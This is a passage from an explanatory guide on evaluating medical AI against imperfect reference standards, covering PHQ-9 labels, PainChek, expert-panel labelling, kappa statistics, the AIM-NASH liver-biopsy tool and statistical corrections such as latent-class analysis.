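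In all three analyses, these figures come only from studies that used semi-structured interviews, in which a trained clinician can rephrase questions, follow up on answers and use judgement. In a fully structured interview, someone without clinical training reads from a script. At the same cut-off, Negeri and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.85 against semi-structured interviews, 0.64 against fully structured ones and 0.74 against the MINI, a short structured interview. They think fully structured interviews wrongly diagnose some people, whom the questionnaire then appears to miss. Anyone quoting a sensitivity for the PHQ-9 should therefore name the interview it was measured against.

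Levis and colleagues obtained the original patient data for these analyses because published results had proved misleading. In an earlier meta-analysis, sensitivity appeared to rise at some stricter cut-offs. That can't happen within one group of patients, because a stricter cut-off never identifies more people. The researchers suspected that some studies had reported results only for the cut-offs that made the questionnaire look good.

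### What a score of 10 means

If 100 of 1,000 patients would meet the criteria for major depression in an interview, a questionnaire with the more favourable figures, a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86, would correctly flag 88 of them. It would also flag 14% of the other 900, which is 126 people. Only 88 of the 214 people flagged, or 41%, would meet the criteria. With the updated figures of 0.85 for both, the share is 39%.

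Changing the cut-off moves the errors around. The last column below applies the estimates from Negeri and colleagues to a prevalence of 10%.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of those flagged who meet the criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more | 0.98 | 0.53 | 19% |
| 10 or more | 0.85 | 0.85 | 39% |
| 15 or more | 0.52 | 0.96 | 59% |

Chen He and colleagues tested an alternative rule that requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. At the same prevalence, about 56% of the people it flags would meet the criteria, but it misses 43% of those who are depressed.

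The PHQ-9 can still be a reasonable screening tool. Screening is meant to produce a list of people for a clinician to assess, and missing few cases means accepting some false alarms. The figures are also somewhat better among the people who would actually be screened, those with no existing diagnosis or treatment. Specificity in this group rose to 0.89, which puts the share at about 46%.

Researchers can overestimate how common depression is if they treat a questionnaire score of 10 as a diagnosis. In *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues report that interviewers diagnosed major depression in 1,389 of 9,242 people, or 15%. The pooled estimate using the questionnaire's cut-off was 24.6%.

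### What the label does to an AI

When developers train a model on "PHQ-9 of 10 or more", the label's errors may or may not average out over many patients, depending on how they relate to the model's inputs.

Suppose first that they are unrelated. Among people with the same interview diagnosis, a wrong score is then equally likely whatever the model's inputs are. If p is a patient's real probability of meeting the interview criteria, the probability of a positive label is

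0.88p + 0.14(1 − p) = 0.14 + 0.74p.

This rises steadily with p, so a good model trained on enough patients would still rank them correctly, but its probabilities would be wrong. A patient with a real risk of 2% would get a prediction of about 15%, and no patient would get one above 88%. The developer wouldn't notice, because the model would be well calibrated against the questionnaire.

The errors may also depend on the model's inputs, in which case more data doesn't help. Defillo and colleagues studied 829 patients at American sleep centres and found that both unusually deep and unusually light sleep, measured from brain waves, were associated with higher PHQ-9 scores. They suggest that the measure could become the basis for automated depression screening during sleep studies. But the PHQ-9 includes questions on sleep, tiredness and concentration. Someone with untreated sleep apnoea could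 score 3 on each of these and 1 for poor appetite, reaching 10 without any low mood or loss of interest. A model trained on sleep recordings could therefore predict such scores very well without detecting depression.

The researchers could remove the sleep and tiredness questions from the score and check whether the association remains. They could also use interview diagnoses as the label, since patients in one of the two studies they drew on had completed the MINI as well. Sleep problems count towards that diagnosis too, but it requires low mood or loss of interest.

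Testing against the questionnaire label would also understate a good model's accuracy, just as testing against the error-prone expert panel did. An AI that agreed with the interviewer about all 1,000 patients would have a reported sensitivity of only 41%. If a team can't interview everyone, it can interview all the patients who screen positive and a random sample of the rest. It must then give each person in the sample extra weight to represent those it didn't interview.

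### PainChek against the Abbey scale

Evaluators can at least check a PHQ-9 score against a clinician's conversation with the patient, but PainChek is intended for patients who can't take part in such a conversation.

The AI scores only the facial movements, such as tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose and parted lips, so it contributes at most 9 of the 42 possible points. Staff score the other 33 items on a checklist, with nine about the voice, seven about movement, seven about behaviour, four about activity and six about the body. Total scores of 7 to 11 count as mild pain, 12 to 15 as moderate and 16 or more as severe.

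On the Abbey Pain Scale, an observer rates six areas, including vocalisation, facial expression and body language, from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe). A total of 3 or more out of 18 is classed as pain.

The main American evidence on the PainChek app comes from five nursing homes, four in Iowa and one in New York. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the study, and two of its five authors work for PainChek. The company's support page, *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, gives more detail. The analysis covered 103 residents with moderate to severe dementia who couldn't reliably report their pain. Each week, two raters assessed a resident at the same time, one with the app and one with the Abbey scale, first at rest and then after movement. Neither knew the other's result or the resident's earlier scores. The plan allowed up to ten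 sessions per resident over at most 16 weeks.

This study is better designed than the London study because different people filled in the two scales. It is also larger than the British care-home study by Babicova and colleagues, in which 302 paired assessments came from only 22 residents.

The company had set a target for each level of pain on the Abbey scale.

| Abbey rating | App gave the same rating | 95% confidence interval | Target | Met? |
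| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pain | 92.6% | 88.7% to 96.8% | Lower limit above 85% | Yes |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0% to 76.1% | Lower limit above 73% | No |
| Moderate | 75% | 65.4% to 86.8% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7% to 100% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |

The targets for moderate and severe pain were easier to meet, because only the estimate had to clear 73%. Under the rule the company used for mild pain, both would have failed. In announcing the FDA's decision, PainChek claimed "strong agreement" with the Abbey scale. That phrase fits the "no pain" results much better than the others. But according to the support page, few residents had severe pain, so the app's ability to assess it is uncertain.

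A nurse needs to know how often a given reading is right. Mak and colleagues also report these predictive values, which were 75.5% for no pain, 89% for mild, 82.8% for moderate and 38.3% for severe. If the first figure is interpreted in the usual way, the Abbey rater recorded some pain in about a quarter of the cases where the app found none. That fits the London results, where the app found pain much less often than the Abbey scale did. For a resident who can't report pain, a false "no pain" is probably more dangerous than a false finding of pain.

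Repeat readings were more consistent with the app (0.73) than with the Abbey scale (0.59), although the confidence intervals overlap. The pain categories were less stable. The second reading matched the first 82% of the time when the first was "no pain", 56% when it was mild pain, 53% when it was moderate and 25% when it was severe. PainChek attributes some of the uncertainty in its results to the Abbey scale's limited reliability. Random error in one scale does lower its agreement with any other, but this doesn't show that the app would have agreed better with the residents' actual pain.

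### What the FDA requires

The FDA's order of October 2025 covers non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia, so it does not cover the hospital patients in London. The app is a prescription device, and only trained doctors, nurses, nursing assistants, psychologists or therapists may use it. The two risks identified in the order are unneeded treatment when the score is too high and untreated pain when it is too low.

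To control them, the FDA requires makers of such software to

- test its accuracy and test-retest reliability on the intended patients, under realistic conditions;
- verify the software, analyse its hazards and describe the algorithm with its inputs and outputs;
- show that the intended users can operate it and interpret the result from the instructions alone;
- state on the label how the tests went, whose data trained the algorithm, for whom the app may not work, and that staff must interpret the score alongside all other clinical information.

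The requirement to list patients for whom the app may not work matters for people with unusual faces or movements. The American study excluded residents who couldn't make facial expressions, for example after a facial palsy. These residents would score low on the nine facial items however much pain they were in, which is an extreme case of differential item functioning. The controls don't require makers to compare the software with patients' own reports, or to show that residents do better when staff use it.

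### Why agreement between observers is weak evidence

PainChek and the Abbey scale both score what an observer can see and hear. Both will miss pain in a resident who lies still and silent, and both may count a frightened resident's groans as pain. Their agreement shows that they measure the same thing, some of which may not be pain.

Two pain scales can correlate strongly with each other even if both mostly measure something other than pain. In a hypothetical example, 40% of the variation in each scale comes from pain, 40% from fear, breathlessness and differences in how expressive people are, and 20% from random error. The two scales then correlate at 0.80, and each correlates with pain at √0.40, or 0.63. If pain accounts for only 10% and the other influences for 70%, the scales still correlate at 0.80, so comparing them would not reveal that their correlation with pain has dropped to 0.32.

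The London data show some sign of this problem. The researchers also used a scale of general discomfort, which covers symptoms such as shortness of breath. At rest, PainChek correlated about as strongly with that scale (0.56, ignoring the sign, because high scores mean comfort) as with PAINAD, another pain scale (0.53). After movement, it correlated clearly more strongly with PAINAD (0.79) than with the discomfort scale (0.56). Sampson and colleagues point out that pain causes discomfort but is not its only cause. On these figures, the app seems better at distinguishing pain from other discomfort when someone is moving than when they are lying in bed.

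Agreement with patients' own reports would be stronger evidence, even though patients forget, play down their pain or misunderstand the question. These errors have little to do with how much someone grimaces, so they are unlikely to produce agreement by accident.

These patients can't report their pain. *Faces of Pain in Dementia*, a study of the app in everyday use, also argues that self-report isn't the gold standard in advanced dementia, because it is often neither valid nor reliable there. This is a good reason to use observer scales, since the pain would otherwise go unassessed, but it doesn't make agreement between two such scales any more informative. The app may be the best tool available, even though nobody knows how closely its scores follow pain.

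### Tests that could add evidence

The most direct test would randomly assign residents to a painkiller or a placebo and score them before and after treatment, using raters who didn't know who had received which. The placebo group is essential because high scores tend to fall anyway. In the London sample, where the average at rest was 3.6 and reliability was 0.69, a patient who scored 9 would be expected to score about 7.3 with a second observer, even without treatment. The drug also must not make people sleepy, because a sedated resident groans and moves less whether or not the pain has gone.

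Researchers could also test the app on people who can still speak, such as patients recovering from surgery or people with mild dementia, and compare its scores with what they report. The London study could have started on this. It states that self-report wasn't possible in its patients, but 24 of the 62 with a severity rating had only mild or very mild dementia. However, it notes that illness, an unfamiliar ward and missing hearing aids can make it hard even for these patients to communicate. Good results would carry over to advanced dementia only if faces and voices still express pain in the same way. To look for changes in how pain is expressed, researchers could check whether agreement with self-report weakens as dementia gets worse, or follow the same people as they lose speech.

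Evaluators should also test the app in situations that cause distress without pain, such as noise, hunger or an unfamiliar carer. If the score rises as much as it does during a painful dressing change, the app is measuring distress. Because the AI supplies only the facial items, evaluators should repeat every test without those items. If the results barely change, they come mainly from the rest of the checklist.

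Some of this may be possible with existing records. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on more than 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. If researchers could link these assessments to the times when staff gave painkillers, they could check whether scores dropped afterwards. But the staff would know about the drug and might expect to see less pain when they filled in the 33 checklist items. The nine facial items would be better evidence because the app scores them itself.

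## Building a reference standard from expert judgement

For many scans and tissue samples, the best available reference standard is the opinion of experts who examine them. The evaluator has to decide what information the experts see, how many of them read each case, whether they know the AI's answer, and how to handle disagreements. These choices can greatly change the AI's reported accuracy.

### What the experts see

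Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and dentists often look for it on X-rays. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI systems that detect it. In 34, the labels came from people reading the same image as the AI or from a source the reviewers couldn't identify. Only eight studies used an independent reference.

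Ordinary dental X-rays miss much of the disease. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study of human cadavers in which raters found 27% of microscopically confirmed lesions on a single digital X-ray and 89% on cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan. An AI that matched those X-ray readers would miss almost three-quarters of the lesions. The cadaver study covered only 86 roots, but X-rays also showed only 55% of the disease visible on CT in a study of 1,508 teeth in living patients.

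One family of commercial products had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference standard was people's readings of the same image, and 47.9% when it was blinded readings of CT scans. The two evaluations may have differed in their patients or software version, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap.

Experts don't always need to see more than the AI does. Pathologists define the stage of scarring in a liver biopsy by how the slide looks, so they only need to see the slide. But a dentist deciding whether to treat a root needs to know the condition of the tooth itself, so a study meant to inform that decision should use CT or tissue where possible. If only X-ray readings exist, the AI's maker can claim that it reads X-rays much as specialists do, but not that it finds 92% of the disease.

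### How many experts read each case

Suppose each reader is right about a yes-or-no finding 80% of the time, and the readers' mistakes are unrelated. If *p* is the accuracy of one reader, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is about 90% here. A majority of five would be right about 94% of the time. This is the main argument for panels, but it applies only to mistakes that readers make separately. If a lesion leaves no trace on the X-ray, five specialists will miss it as surely as one.

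To save time, evaluators often ask two expert readers first and bring in a third only when those two disagree. For a yes-or-no finding, this gives the same label as asking all three, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The first two readers in the example would agree on 68% of cases, leaving 32% for the third. But the third reader has to work as the first two did, without knowing their answers or that they disagreed.

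Some labels from this procedure are more trustworthy than others. When the first two readers in the example agree, they are right 94% of the time. When the third breaks a tie, the label is right only 80% of the time, no better than one reader working alone. More generally, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that an adjudicator's decision is one more expert opinion, and that a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

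### Whether the experts know the AI's answer

*Incorporation bias* arises when the reference standard includes the result of the test being evaluated. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) describe an unusually direct case in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study with the same title. The original study compared an AI with veterinary radiologists on 50 sets of X-rays from dogs and cats. It classed each finding as normal or abnormal by the median opinion of all the case's readers, including the AI.

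Such a vote can greatly increase the AI's measured agreement with the panel. Suppose a panel consists of two radiologists, each right 80% of the time, and an AI that chooses between two answers at random. The AI is outvoted only when both radiologists disagree with it, which happens in 34% of cases, so it agrees with the panel 66% of the time. An AI as accurate as the radiologists would agree with this panel 84% of the time, but with an independent panel of three such radiologists only 74% of the time. The veterinary study averaged between five and six radiologists per case, so the AI's vote carried less weight there.

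The study also sorted findings into clear and ambiguous by how much the readers differed, again counting the AI as a reader. It reported that the AI outperformed the median radiologist in both groups, but Joslyn and colleagues think this result could be an artefact of the sorting.

The bias can also enter after the labelling. If experts re-examine only the cases where the AI disagreed with them, every label they change turns a disagreement into an agreement, and nobody looks for cases where both were wrong. They should therefore also recheck a random sample of the cases where they and the AI agreed.

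Experts may also answer differently when they can see an algorithm's suggestions. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, used a collection of breast-cancer images in which five readers had marked cell nuclei first without suggestions and later with them. He compared their answers on 1,144 candidate nuclei with those of a separate AI that had produced none of the suggestions. In 19.6% of the pairs of reader and nucleus, the reader switched between agreeing and disagreeing with this AI. The 515 switches in one direction almost cancelled out the 503 in the other, so overall agreement was 54.7% in both sessions, and comparing only those rates would miss the changes.

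The suggestions may not have caused the switches, because readers' answers also vary from day to day and the session without suggestions always came first. Olayinka also estimated how often the AI would agree with a new reader of similar training, and the estimate ranged from 41% to 65% depending on the assumptions in his statistical model. The AI's answer was yes for 52% of the nuclei, so guessing would produce agreement about half the time. Five readers and five patients are too few to show whether the AI does better than guessing.

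### Settling disagreements

A majority vote is quick and easy to repeat, but it overrules a lone reader who noticed something the others missed. In a discussion, that reader can point it out, but junior readers may defer to a senior colleague, and the final label won't show that they did. It is safer for each reader to record an answer independently before the discussion starts.

Scores with several levels need an extra rule, because three readers can give three different answers. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Sanyal and colleagues in which two panels of three pathologists scored the same 100 liver biopsies. If at least two members of a panel gave the same score, that score was final, and the panel met only when all three differed. Other trials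 have used the middle score instead of holding a meeting.

The evaluator can also leave the experts' disagreement unresolved and record the spread of their opinions as a set of probabilities. It helps to know how much the experts disagree before choosing an approach.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The percentage of cases on which two readers agree can be high simply because both give the same answer nearly every time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

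kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The expected agreement is how often the two readers would agree if each kept their own share of positive answers but assigned them to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows two pairs of readers, with each pair agreeing on 80 of 100 cases.

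| | Both call half the cases positive | Both call 90% positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say positive | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first says positive | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says positive | 10 | 10 |
| Both say negative | 40 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | −0.02 / 0.18 = −0.11 |

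Each reader in the second pair calls ten cases negative, and the other calls all ten of those positive, so there is no evidence that they can recognise a healthy patient. The low kappa is a reasonable warning here. But kappa also tends to be low when almost all the patients are ill, even if the readers are good, because a few errors then make up most of the negative answers. Evaluators should publish the full table alongside kappa and be wary of comparing kappas from samples with different mixes of patients.

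For ordered scores, such as stages of scarring from 0 to 4, a disagreement of one stage should count for less than a disagreement of four. *Weighted kappa* allows for this. With linear weights, it is

weighted kappa = 1 − (average distance between the readers / average distance expected by chance).

If two readers are 0.4 stages apart on average and chance would put them 1.2 stages apart, weighted kappa is 0.67. Some researchers square the distances first, which makes large disagreements count for much more and often gives a higher figure. Sanyal and colleagues' two panels had a kappa for scarring of 0.71 with linear weights and 0.82 with squared weights on the same biopsies. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to compare with others unless its weights are reported.

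### AIM-NASH and the liver-biopsy panel

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), formerly called NASH, is a severe form of fatty liver disease. Drug trials use liver biopsies to select patients and judge whether they improve. Pathologists score each biopsy for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), swollen liver cells, called ballooning (0 to 2), and scarring, called fibrosis (0 to 4). Whether these scores predict how patients fare is a separate question that concerns the choice of trial outcome.

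PathAI's AIM-NASH scores scanned slides, and a pathologist then accepts or rejects each score. In February 2025, the European Medicines Agency accepted it for use in trials. The FDA (2025) followed in December, calling it the first AI drug development tool it had qualified.

The main study covered 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Two expert liver pathologists scored each biopsy to set the reference standard. When they disagreed, a third, who didn't know about the disagreement, broke the tie. PathAI then used linearly weighted kappa to measure how well two groups agreed with this panel. One group was eight pathologists working individually without the AI, with at least three reading each biopsy. The other was six pathologists who reviewed the AI's scores. The AI-assisted readings counted as *non-inferior* if the confidence interval for the difference in kappa stayed above −0.1, and as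 *superior* if it stayed above zero.

| Feature | Individual pathologists and panel | AI-assisted pathologists and panel | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Result | Sanyal's two panels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | Non-inferior | 0.83 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | Superior | 0.46 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | Superior | 0.51 |
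| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | Non-inferior | 0.71 |

"Superior" here means closer to the panel. PathAI trained the scoring model on the judgements of ten pathologists, after estimating and correcting for each one's tendency to score high or low. A pooled judgement like this will usually be closer to a panel's than one person's is. It will also be closer to the truth if pathologists' mistakes are unrelated. But if they share a habit, such as overlooking a certain kind of swollen cell, the AI has probably learned it, and the panel will mark the resulting errors as correct. The FDA summarised the evidence more modestly, saying that the AI-assisted and individual readings were "similar" in how they compared with expert consensus.

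The result for ballooning is more convincing than the one for inflammation. In an earlier study of 607 biopsies, the AI without a pathologist scored well above individual readers on ballooning (0.597 against 0.430) but about the same on inflammation (0.412 against 0.402). In the main study, the AI alone scored almost the same on inflammation as before (0.416), and it became superior because the individual readers' score fell to 0.297. PathAI pointed to the larger and more varied set of biopsies, which may explain the fall.

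The non-inferiority margin of 0.1 was also generous for a feature on which the experts barely agree. Given the width of the intervals, a tool with a kappa of only about 0.25 for inflammation would have passed.

The European Medicines Agency had a more basic objection: the AI and one pathologist are supposed to replace a panel in trials, so matching a second panel matters more than matching a lone pathologist. PathAI responded by combining the individual readings into a makeshift second panel. The AI-assisted readings were slightly further from the reference panel than this second panel was, but within the margin. The last column of the table gives a rough outside comparison, which suggests that the AI-assisted readings are about as close to a panel as another panel would be on inflammation and ballooning, but not on fat or fibrosis. Small gaps in this comparison mean little because the biopsies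 were different.

Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Many trials enrol patients at fibrosis stages 2 and 3. Compared with individual readers, the tool recognised 9.3 percentage points more of the patients whom the panel put at those stages, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the others. A trial that used the tool would probably enrol more patients whom a panel would have excluded.

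### Why the assisted readers agreed almost perfectly

PathAI had several pathologists review the AI's scores for the same 79 biopsies. Kappas between pathologists ranged from 0.91 to 1, and every pair agreed perfectly on inflammation. Without the AI, the kappas for inflammation on these biopsies ranged from −0.05 to 0.47.

The workflow explains much of this. Pathologists reject the AI's score only if it differs from theirs by at least two points, so a pathologist who would have scored ballooning as 1 accepts the AI's 2. Differences of one point occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and differences of two points in fewer than 2%. The final scores are therefore nearly always the AI's, and the AI alone agreed with the panel almost exactly as well as the assisted pathologists did.

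Consistent scores are useful in a trial, because random differences between readers can hide the effect of a drug. But the pathologists' agreement isn't evidence that the scores are right, since they all started from the same answer. For the same reason, a developer couldn't use such readings as the reference standard for the next version of the AI.

Some of the evidence for AIM-NASH comes from finished trials whose biopsies PathAI rescored using the AI alone, without a panel. In a trial of the MASH drug resmetirom, the AI's readings showed the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning dropping by at least two points in 41% of treated patients and 19% of those on placebo. The figures were 56% and 26% for the trial's central pathologist, and 42% and 19% for a second reader. All three sets of readings distinguished the drug from the placebo, which is some reason to think that the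 AI's scores follow the disease. In a trial of semaglutide, the AI's scores showed a clearer relation between dose and response than the pathologists' scores had, but smaller effects at the lower doses. The clearer relation favours the AI only if the drug's true effect follows the same pattern.

### Scoring an AI against uncertain labels

Dermatologists assessing a skin problem often give a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that could explain it. Evaluators usually reduce several such lists to one label. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, use the lists to estimate how probable each condition is. A few lists can't determine these probabilities exactly, so the researchers draw many plausible sets of probabilities, score the AI against each set and average the results. The variation in scores between sets shows how uncertain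 the AI's score is.

Suppose the lists for one photograph suggest a 60% chance of eczema, 30% of psoriasis and 10% of ringworm. With a single label, an AI that answers "eczema" gets full marks and one that answers "psoriasis" gets none. If the score is averaged over the probabilities, they get 0.6 and 0.3. Stutz and colleagues found substantial uncertainty in a large part of their skin-condition data. The usual method overestimated performance, and the figures could change by several percentage points. No single answer to this photograph could earn more than 0.6, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the AI is worse than people thought. A fair comparison with dermatologists would score them the same way.

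Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, object that a majority vote treats an image that 6 of 10 experts call positive exactly like one that all 10 call positive. They count the first image as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one, and calculate a "soft" area under the ROC curve from these fractions. For example, suppose all the experts call X-ray A positive, 60% call B positive and none call C positive. By majority vote, A and B are both positive, so a model that ranks them B, A, C gets a perfect area of 1.0, and so does one that ranks them A, B, C. The soft areas are 0.71 and 0.89. (Even the better ranking falls short of 1, because B counts partly as a negative case.)

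Lionetti and colleagues tested four image models on nine tasks involving skin lesions and chest X-rays, and the soft measures often changed which model ranked first. Their rankings were also more stable when the researchers resampled the annotations. However, students labelled the skin lesions, so some of their disagreement probably came from inexperience. Soft measures don't separate inexperience from real ambiguity, and a model scores higher for reproducing the disagreement from either.

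A simpler approach is to report results separately for clear and disputed cases. Elangovan and colleagues did this with 500 chest X-rays, using the majority view of five radiologists as the label for each. They then scored three other radiologists and several general-purpose AI models against these labels. The other radiologists matched the label 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous, but 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

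Pooling the unanimous and disputed cases would hide a large weakness in the models. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. When the task was to spot medical devices on the X-ray, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the unanimous cases, more than 0.22 ahead of both Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On the most disputed cases, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. These last scores measure only agreement with a majority of three radiologists against two, and the two may have been right. Newer models may have closed the gap on the unanimous cases, but the effect of pooling comes from the labels and would recur with any model.

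### One label or a record of the disagreement

A single label is easiest to justify when experts are judging a fact they can't observe directly. A tooth either has inflamed bone around its root or it doesn't, and a three-to-two vote doesn't make it 60% diseased. Nor is the share of votes a good estimate of the probability of disease. If readers are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a three-to-two vote for disease means an 80% chance of disease when half of all such teeth are diseased, but only a 31% chance when one in ten is. Turning votes into probabilities takes a statistical model of the readers' errors, which has its own problems. Many decisions also need a single answer, such as whether to enrol a patient in a trial.

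For some cases, such as borderline plasma cells in bone marrow, there may be no fact beyond the experts' judgement that determines the right label. Using a single label then makes the experts seem more certain than they were. An AI that gives such a cell a probability of 50% is counted as wrong whichever label is used, and one that confidently guesses the majority view scores better than it should.

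Keeping the individual readings leaves an evaluator free to take either view, because a consensus can still be worked out from them later. If only the consensus is kept, the readings can't be recovered. Storing them takes almost no extra effort once the experts have done the work, and Lionetti and colleagues urge dataset makers to publish them. A sensible default is to base the headline figure on the consensus and to report beside it the AI's performance on unanimous and on disputed cases. The soft measures are worth adding when the disagreement comes from the case itself rather than from careless or inexperienced readers.

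If a hidden fact exists, the money for extra readers may be better spent on a better test. For the dental X-rays, that test would be a CT scan of the disputed teeth and of a random sample of the undisputed ones. The random sample is necessary because specialists can all agree that a tooth is healthy when the X-ray doesn't show the lesion.

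## Estimating accuracy when every test makes errors

Often no better test is available, and the evaluator has to compare the AI with a reference standard that is sometimes wrong. The results can still be useful. Algebra shows how the reference's errors distort the AI's measured accuracy, and statistical models can sometimes correct the distortion. How well the correction works depends mostly on whether the AI and the reference tend to be wrong about the same patients.

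### How a faulty reference distorts the figures

Suppose 10% of 20,000 patients have a disease. The AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and the reference standard has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Assume for now *conditional independence*, which means that among people with the same true status, the errors of the two tests are unrelated. The AI then detects 95% of the sick patients whom the reference standard detects and 95% of those the reference standard misses.

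| Reference | AI | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | 1,520 | 45 | 1,565 |
| Positive | Negative | 80 | 855 | 935 |
| Negative | Positive | 380 | 855 | 1,235 |
| Negative | Negative | 20 | 16,245 | 16,265 |

The evaluator sees only the last column. The reference classifies 2,500 patients as positive, and the AI classifies 1,565 of them as positive, so its apparent sensitivity is 63%. Of the 17,500 patients the reference classifies as negative, the AI classifies 16,265 as negative, so its apparent specificity is 93%. The AI's sensitivity looks low mostly because 855 of its 935 apparent misses are healthy people whom it correctly cleared.

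In general, if p is the prevalence, Se and Sp are the AI's sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR are the reference's,

apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × SeR + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − SpR)] / [p × SeR + (1 − p)(1 − SpR)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × Sp × SpR + p(1 − Se)(1 − SeR)] / [(1 − p) × SpR + p(1 − SeR)].

The AI's apparent sensitivity and specificity both depend on prevalence. If half the patients were ill, they would be 90% and 79%. Two hospitals could therefore report quite different figures for the same AI and the same reference, even if both tests worked equally well at each hospital.

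Errors that the AI shares with the reference raise its measured sensitivity and specificity. In the extreme case, the AI finds every sick patient the reference finds and repeats all 900 of the reference's false alarms. Its true sensitivity and specificity are still both 95%, but the evaluator would report 100% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the usual reference test, blood culture (growing bacteria from a blood sample), finds only half the cases but raises no false alarms. A hypothetical new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, and 20% of the patients tested have typhoid. If the new test's errors are unrelated to those of the culture, it appears to have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 82%. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients,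 its apparent sensitivity can rise to 96%, because it finds 96% of the cases the culture finds. It would then find only 64% of the cases the culture misses, but the evaluator cannot identify those cases.

This may happen in practice. Across 16 comparisons with blood culture, tests that detect the bacterium's genetic material had a pooled sensitivity of 96%. Most of these tests also used blood, so both methods could easily miss a patient with few bacteria in the sample.

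### Correcting for errors of a known size

If earlier research has established how often the reference is wrong, an evaluator can work backwards. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles, found seven such correction methods. Under conditional independence, the algebra for sensitivity is short:

corrected sensitivity = (B − f × A) / (R − f).

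Here B is the share of patients positive on both tests, A the share positive on the AI, R the share positive on the reference, and f the reference's false-alarm rate. In the example, these are 7.825%, 14%, 12.5% and 5%, and the formula gives the true value of 95%.

The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on f, the reference's false-alarm rate. An evaluator who mistakenly believed that f was 3% would get a corrected sensitivity of 78%, which looks reasonable, so the error would be easy to miss. One who believed it was 7% would get 124%, which is impossible and so shows that an assumption is wrong.

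The correction also fails if the tests share errors. Suppose the evaluator knows the prevalence and the reference's accuracy exactly, but doesn't know how many of the reference's 900 false alarms the AI repeats. All three rows below fit the observed counts perfectly.

| Share of the reference's false alarms that the AI repeats | Healthy people among the 1,565 positive on both | AI's sensitivity | AI's specificity |
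| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (independent errors) | 45 | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 180 | 87% | 94% |
| 50% | 450 | 70% | 92% |

The calculation assumes that the AI does equally well on sick patients the reference finds and on those it misses. Collecting data on more patients would not help the evaluator choose between the rows. The evaluator needs some other reason to believe one of them, such as knowledge of how the AI was built.

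### Latent-class analysis

Usually nobody knows the reference's error rates either. *Latent-class analysis* estimates each test's accuracy and the prevalence of the disease using only the pattern of agreement among the tests. The "latent classes" are the hidden groups of people with and without the disease.

1. Give every patient all the tests and count how often each combination of results occurs.
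2. Write down how often each combination should occur, given the unknown prevalence, sensitivities and specificities. For two tests, the share positive on both should be p × Se1 × Se2 + (1 − p)(1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2).
3. Have a computer search for the values that make the observed counts most probable.
4. Use those values to calculate how likely the disease is for each combination of results.

This works only if the counts contain enough information. Two tests have four possible combinations of results, but the shares must add up to 100%, so they supply only three free observations. The five unknowns are two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that a second population solves the problem. It adds three observations and only one unknown, its own prevalence, for a total of six observations and six unknowns. Three tests in a single population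 also suffice, with seven free observations for seven unknowns. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general rule that R tests require at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations.

Agreement can reveal accuracy because, under conditional independence, two tests agree more often than chance only because both respond to the disease. The excess in the share positive on both is

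p(1 − p) × (Se1 + Sp1 − 1) × (Se2 + Sp2 − 1).

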